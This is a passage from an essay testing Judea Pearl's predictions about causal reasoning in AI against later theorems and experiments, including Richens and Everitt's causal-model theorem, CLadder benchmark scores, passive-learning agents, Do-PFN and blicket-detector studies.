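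Pearl also sees a role for language models. In *Communications of the ACM* in December 2024, he said that machine learning and causal inference could work in "symbiotic harmony". *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, published in the same magazine, describes the same division of labour as his 2018 inference engine. He went further with Peterman, saying he saw no impediment to a system reaching general AI if it combined the abilities of language models with a calculus for interventions and counterfactuals. Pearl and Mackenzie brought out a revised edition of *The Book of Why*, with a new preface, on 20 October 2026, and the publisher's description presents causal models as a "blueprint for causal AI".

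### What Pearl's view predicts

Pearl made three claims in these interviews that experiments could show to be wrong.

Pearl told Mackenzie that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, so anyone who asked about a different problem with the same structure, "say about inoculations", would have to start prompting from scratch. An inoculation problem with the same equations as the firing squad can test this. A ministry may order an inoculation campaign. If it does, a clinic director instructs two nurses, each nurse gives the patient a dose, and either dose is enough to make her immune. The patient is immune. Would she be immune if the first nurse had stayed at home? The answer is yes, but if immunity takes both doses, it is no. A program that had only memorised the firing squad answer would probably still answer yes.

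Pearl also discussed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. He put it at "level one and three-fourths", because such a program gets data on interventions. But he said that the program cannot infer anything about an action it has not tried, or about doing A and B together when it has tried them only separately.

The firing squad example shows why this could be so. Suppose a robot has stopped rifleman A at some executions and rifleman B at others, and the prisoner died every time. With the four equations, the robot could work out that stopping both men would save the prisoner. It could not work this out from its trials alone, because the results would have been the same if a third rifleman, whom it had never noticed, also fired on the captain's signal.

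Pearl illustrated the claim with chess, but it is too strong there. A program that could infer nothing about untried moves would have no basis for choosing a move in most games, since it soon reaches positions it has never seen. Pearl explained to Peterman that Arthur Samuel's early checkers program handled new positions by learning how much weight to give various features, which recur from one position to another. Game programs also use the rules to look ahead. Pearl could fairly call the rules a causal model, but then his prediction applies only to learners that neither have nor form one. Since developers now train language models by trial and error too, one could test this on them by giving a model the separate effects of several actions, with enough information about the mechanism to determine their joint effect, and asking what happens if somebody does them all.

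The remaining prediction is that a language model cannot discover causes from raw data without human text. This is hard to test literally, because a language model that had read nothing would not understand the request. Researchers could instead simulate a made-up disease, with causes nobody has written about, and let the model choose its own experiments. The model would have read about how scientists work but not about this disease, so if it found the causes, it could not have copied them. A fair test must include experiments because, as the two coins show, a human scientist could also fail with passive records alone.

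## Can a system trained to predict learn cause and effect for itself?

One theorem bears on all three of Pearl's predictions about what training can put inside a network. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that keeps making good decisions after enough different changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The result does not depend on the agent's architecture or how it was trained.

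### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

Suppose a skipper earns one point for sailing in calm weather, loses one for sailing into a storm and gets zero for staying in port. She should sail whenever the chance of a storm is below one half. Her barometer usually reads low before a storm. We want to test whether she knows that barometers don't cause storms, but we can only describe changes to her world and watch what she decides. She can't look at the barometer or the sky.

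We first tell her that somebody has pushed the needle to low, and she sails. We then tell her that on some days, chosen at random, an outside force will bring on a storm instead, and we raise the share of those days until she stays in port. Say she switches at one third. If she decides well, a storm must then be exactly as likely as not. With p for the chance of a storm when somebody pushes the needle to low,

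1/3 + 2/3 × p = 1/2

so p is 1/4. We then repeat the exercise with the needle pushed to high. If she switches at one third again, pushing the needle makes no difference to the weather. A skipper who had learned only that low readings go with storms might have stayed in port as soon as she heard about the needle, and she would have lost money by it.

Richens and Everitt use switching points like this one to work backwards from the payoff through the variables that influence it, until they have the whole diagram and its probabilities.

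The conditions are demanding. The agent must decide well after changes to any variable in its environment, including random mixtures of changes, given only a description of the change and no practice. Its decisions must not affect the variables that its payoff depends on (for example, sailing doesn't cause storms), although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases where they do. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. Like the causal hierarchy theorem, the result covers almost all environments. If the agent is slightly imperfect, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may lack the weakest causal links.

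An agent that decides well after every such intervention can obviously answer some rung-two questions, so the premise already contains part of the conclusion. The rest is less obvious. Although the skipper only chooses between sailing and staying, choices like hers can reveal causal relations between variables she never observes.

The theorem supports Pearl's view that a robust general intelligence needs a causal model, but not the view that people have to build one in, because the agent could have acquired its model in any way. It also doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data don't determine which model is correct. A network trained only on a log of barometer readings and storms would face the problem of the two coins, and it could not become a reliable skipper without some further assumption.

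In a follow-up, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the agent's goals. The agent sees the full state of its environment, and its goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another. By giving it either-or goals and watching which one it pursues, they can recover the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

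√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. With P at 0.5 and δ at 10%, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of 50 steps and 0.03 for goals of 500. The result does not extend to agents that aim only at the immediate outcome of their next action, which they can do perfectly without any such model.

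Engineers call an agent "model-free" if it learns what to do without an explicit model of its environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, since an agent that can reach long-term goals contains a model whether or not anybody intended it to. The two theorems come close to proving Pearl's forecast about "model-blind" learning right if the term describes what a system contains after training, but they don't support it if the term describes how the system learns.

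An agent also needs less than a full causal model to pursue new goals. If a storm breaks and a barometer's needle drops within the same time step, the probabilities of the next state can be the same whether the storm causes the drop or the drop causes the storm. The agent can do without knowing which is the cause as long as its surroundings don't change, but it needs to know if someone starts moving the needle by hand.

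### New stories with the same structure

Pearl said in 2023 that anyone who gave ChatGPT a new problem with the same structure as the firing squad would have to start prompting from scratch. CLadder, the benchmark of small generated stories that Molak mentioned to him, can test this claim. Jin and colleagues released it the same year. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each question starts as a causal graph of on-off variables and a query. A causal engine computes the answer, and a template turns all of this into English. The language model is told which variable affects which, usually with some probabilities, and answers yes or no.

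The main dataset has 10,112 questions across the three rungs. In some, an unrelated variable replaces one of the sensible ones, so that, for example, ear shape affects tar in the lungs. In others, every variable is a made-up word, as in "zory affects gwet", so a model cannot rely on what it has read about the subject.

*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) reports the original results for GPT-4, which got 62% right, where guessing would get about 50%. A prompt that led it through the steps of a causal calculation raised this to 70%, with 83% on association, 67% on intervention and 62% on counterfactuals. Using made-up words in the questions made almost no difference, so GPT-4 was not relying on familiar facts, but its reasoning was not very reliable either. Vamosi and Forkert themselves tested Qwen3, a small open model trained to reason step by step before answering, and it scored 94% on association,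 90% on intervention and 72% on counterfactuals.

Newer models do better still. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder's program. They also trained a random forest, a simple program that combines many decision trees, on superficial features such as question length, certain phrases and the first two numbers.

| | All questions | Average effect of an action | Counterfactuals in stories without chance |
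|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 98.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 99.6% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 99.1% | 93.4% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 96.8% | 48.6% |

Clarke and colleagues think the language models have learned shortcuts from copies of CLadder on the internet. Many questions about the effect of an action can be answered just by comparing the first two probabilities. When they deleted the causal graph from the questions, five leading models' accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when they deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

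The last of these is hard to reconcile with sound reasoning. The deleted graphs are weaker evidence, because a reader can often infer the graph from the numbers. For example, someone who sees recovery rates listed separately for men and women can guess that gender matters.

Clarke and colleagues also tried a second benchmark, CounterBench. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 50% on it even with reasoning, while the random forest scored 79%. This could mean the models' skill doesn't carry over. But GPT-3.5 also scored about 50%, and it is odd for models so far apart in ability to do equally badly, so something in the format or wording of the questions may be causing them all to fail.

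The last column of the table is the most relevant to Pearl's prediction because the firing squad is a counterfactual question in a story without chance. The random forest did no better than a coin toss here, so its shortcuts cannot explain the 94%. Subtler shortcuts might explain it, since Clarke and colleagues found that even a 3-billion-parameter model scored above 94% overall after training on 16,000 CLadder questions. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that a model trained on a different set of causal questions carried its skill over to CLadder and other benchmarks, though the same shortcuts might work on all of them.

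Pearl could answer that CLadder, like the firing squad story, supplies the causal model. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that each question contains the graph and the numbers needed for the answer. The inoculation problem would also supply these, though, and Pearl still expected ChatGPT to need fresh prompting for it. His prediction was close to right for GPT-4, but it looks false for the models of 2026, unless the shortcuts turn out to explain the whole score.

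### A causal link that was missing from training

Pearl's second prediction was that a program that learns by trial and error can infer nothing about actions it has not tried, or about combining two actions it has tried only separately. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a related test on a more restricted learner that could only watch somebody else's trials.

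The experiment uses a simulated world with five variables, A to E, whose causal links change in every episode. An expert program sets each variable in turn and observes what happens. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chooses the best intervention. A network learns to predict the expert's actions from records of many episodes. D never influences E in those episodes, even indirectly.

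The researchers then let the network act for itself in episodes where E depended mainly on D or on a chain of causes running through D. It carried out the experiments, learned the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Simple rules, such as repeating whichever earlier action gave E its highest value or following the correlations, can also do fairly well. But the network's choices matched the best ones significantly more often than they matched any of the four simple rules the researchers tried. In a version with ten variables, the network also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, including sets of five it had never seen the expert investigate.

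Lampinen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out by experimenting whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. In the four worked examples in its prompt, only two of these features were ever the answer. Chinchilla could still identify the third when it was the answer, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

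The paper quotes Pearl's statement that a system which optimises any property of the observed data stays on the first rung. Pearl's best answer is that the expert's records are not first-rung data, since they show what happened when somebody intervened. Lampinen and colleagues agree, and they apply the point to language models, arguing that experimental results in a scientific paper are still interventional data for someone who reads about them instead of running the experiment. This answer makes the network's success consistent with the theorem, but Pearl can no longer infer from the theorem that a passive learner is stuck on the first rung. The network had learned how to find a causal model of the new episode without being given one.

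However, the experiment doesn't settle Pearl's prediction about actions. The network had already set every variable once before it chose, and the researchers didn't test whether it could predict the effect of changing two variables together. Where separate effects add up, a learner could discover that and predict the joint effect, but in the firing squad example they don't add up.

### Tables of numbers and no text

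Pearl's remaining prediction is that a language model could not discover causes from raw data without human text. *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on millions of simulated structural causal models and no text. For each model, the simulator produced a table of passive observations and the outcomes of some interventions, and the network had to predict the outcomes from the table. After training, it estimates the effect of an action from a new table without being given a causal diagram.

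Do-PFN is a small model, with 7.3 million parameters, and took 48 hours to train on a single graphics card. On more than 1,000 simulated datasets built from six kinds of causal diagram, it did about as well as methods that were given the true diagram, and better than standard methods that estimate effects without it.

The two coins show that this method does not get around the causal hierarchy theorem. Suppose the simulator produces each of the three explanations of their agreement equally often. If we place X heads up, the chance of heads on Y is 0.8 when X causes Y and 0.5 otherwise. A perfectly trained network that saw the coin record would answer with the average, 0.6, which is wrong in all three cases, and a longer record would not change that answer. Robertson and colleagues state that their method does not make every causal effect possible to estimate. They prove that training pushes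 the network towards the best prediction for the mix of models in the simulator, and they report that its predictions reflect the uncertainty when the data do not determine an effect.

So Pearl could rightly say that the simulated models supply the assumptions. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) finds that networks of this type differ mainly in the causal structures built into their simulators. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026), which classes CausalPFN, another 2025 network, as one of this type, warns that their estimates can be biased when the simulator doesn't match the real process. But people do less here than in Pearl's inference engine, where the user draws a diagram for each problem. The designers describe once, in general terms, what causal models tend to be like, and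 the network handles each problem from there.

### Language models run their own experiments

Pearl's example of learning without reading was a baby who finds out which toys make a noise. Psychologists have studied very similar learning since 2000 with the blicket detector, a machine that switches on when certain objects are placed on it. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave a version of this task to 102 adults and to six language models from 2025. Players test any combinations they like of four objects, then name the ones that work and decide whether the machine switches on with any one of those or needs all of them together. With 32 possible answers, a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

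When the machine needed all the working objects together, GPT-5 got the full answer in 22 of 24 trials (92%), compared with 34 of 51 adults (67%). When any one of them was enough, GPT-5 was right every time, as were 48 of 51 adults. The other models did much worse on the "all" rule, ranging from 15 of 24 for GPT-5 mini to 1 of 24 for DeepSeek's chat model. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), an earlier study had found that language-model agents reliably inferred "any" rules but failed on "all" rules, so GPT-5's result was an advance.

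Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models generally do worse than the top human performers on the "all" rule. But they define top performers as people with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. The top performers did need fewer tests, an average of 8.5 compared with 10.4 in GPT-5's successful trials.

Another group of adults watched other people's tests instead of choosing their own. Under the "all" rule, they identified the right objects 45% of the time, compared with 69% for those who ran the tests. Both groups had the same data, so Pearl's ladder cannot explain the difference. How much people learned also depended on whether they were testing their own ideas.

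Pearl could object that GPT-5 was trained on plenty of text about experiments, and very probably about blicket detectors, which the researchers disguised only by calling the working objects "nexioms". The task also lists the possible causes and offers just two rules, whereas a scientist investigating malaria has to think of mosquitoes in the first place. Both points limit what the result shows about discovery, but GPT-5 could not have learned from any text which objects would work in a particular trial, so it must have found that out by experiment. Pearl's prediction can therefore still hold only in its literal form, for a system trained without any human text, which the blicket study did not test. Do-PFN works without text, but it learned from simulated causal models, so it did not start from raw data alone either.
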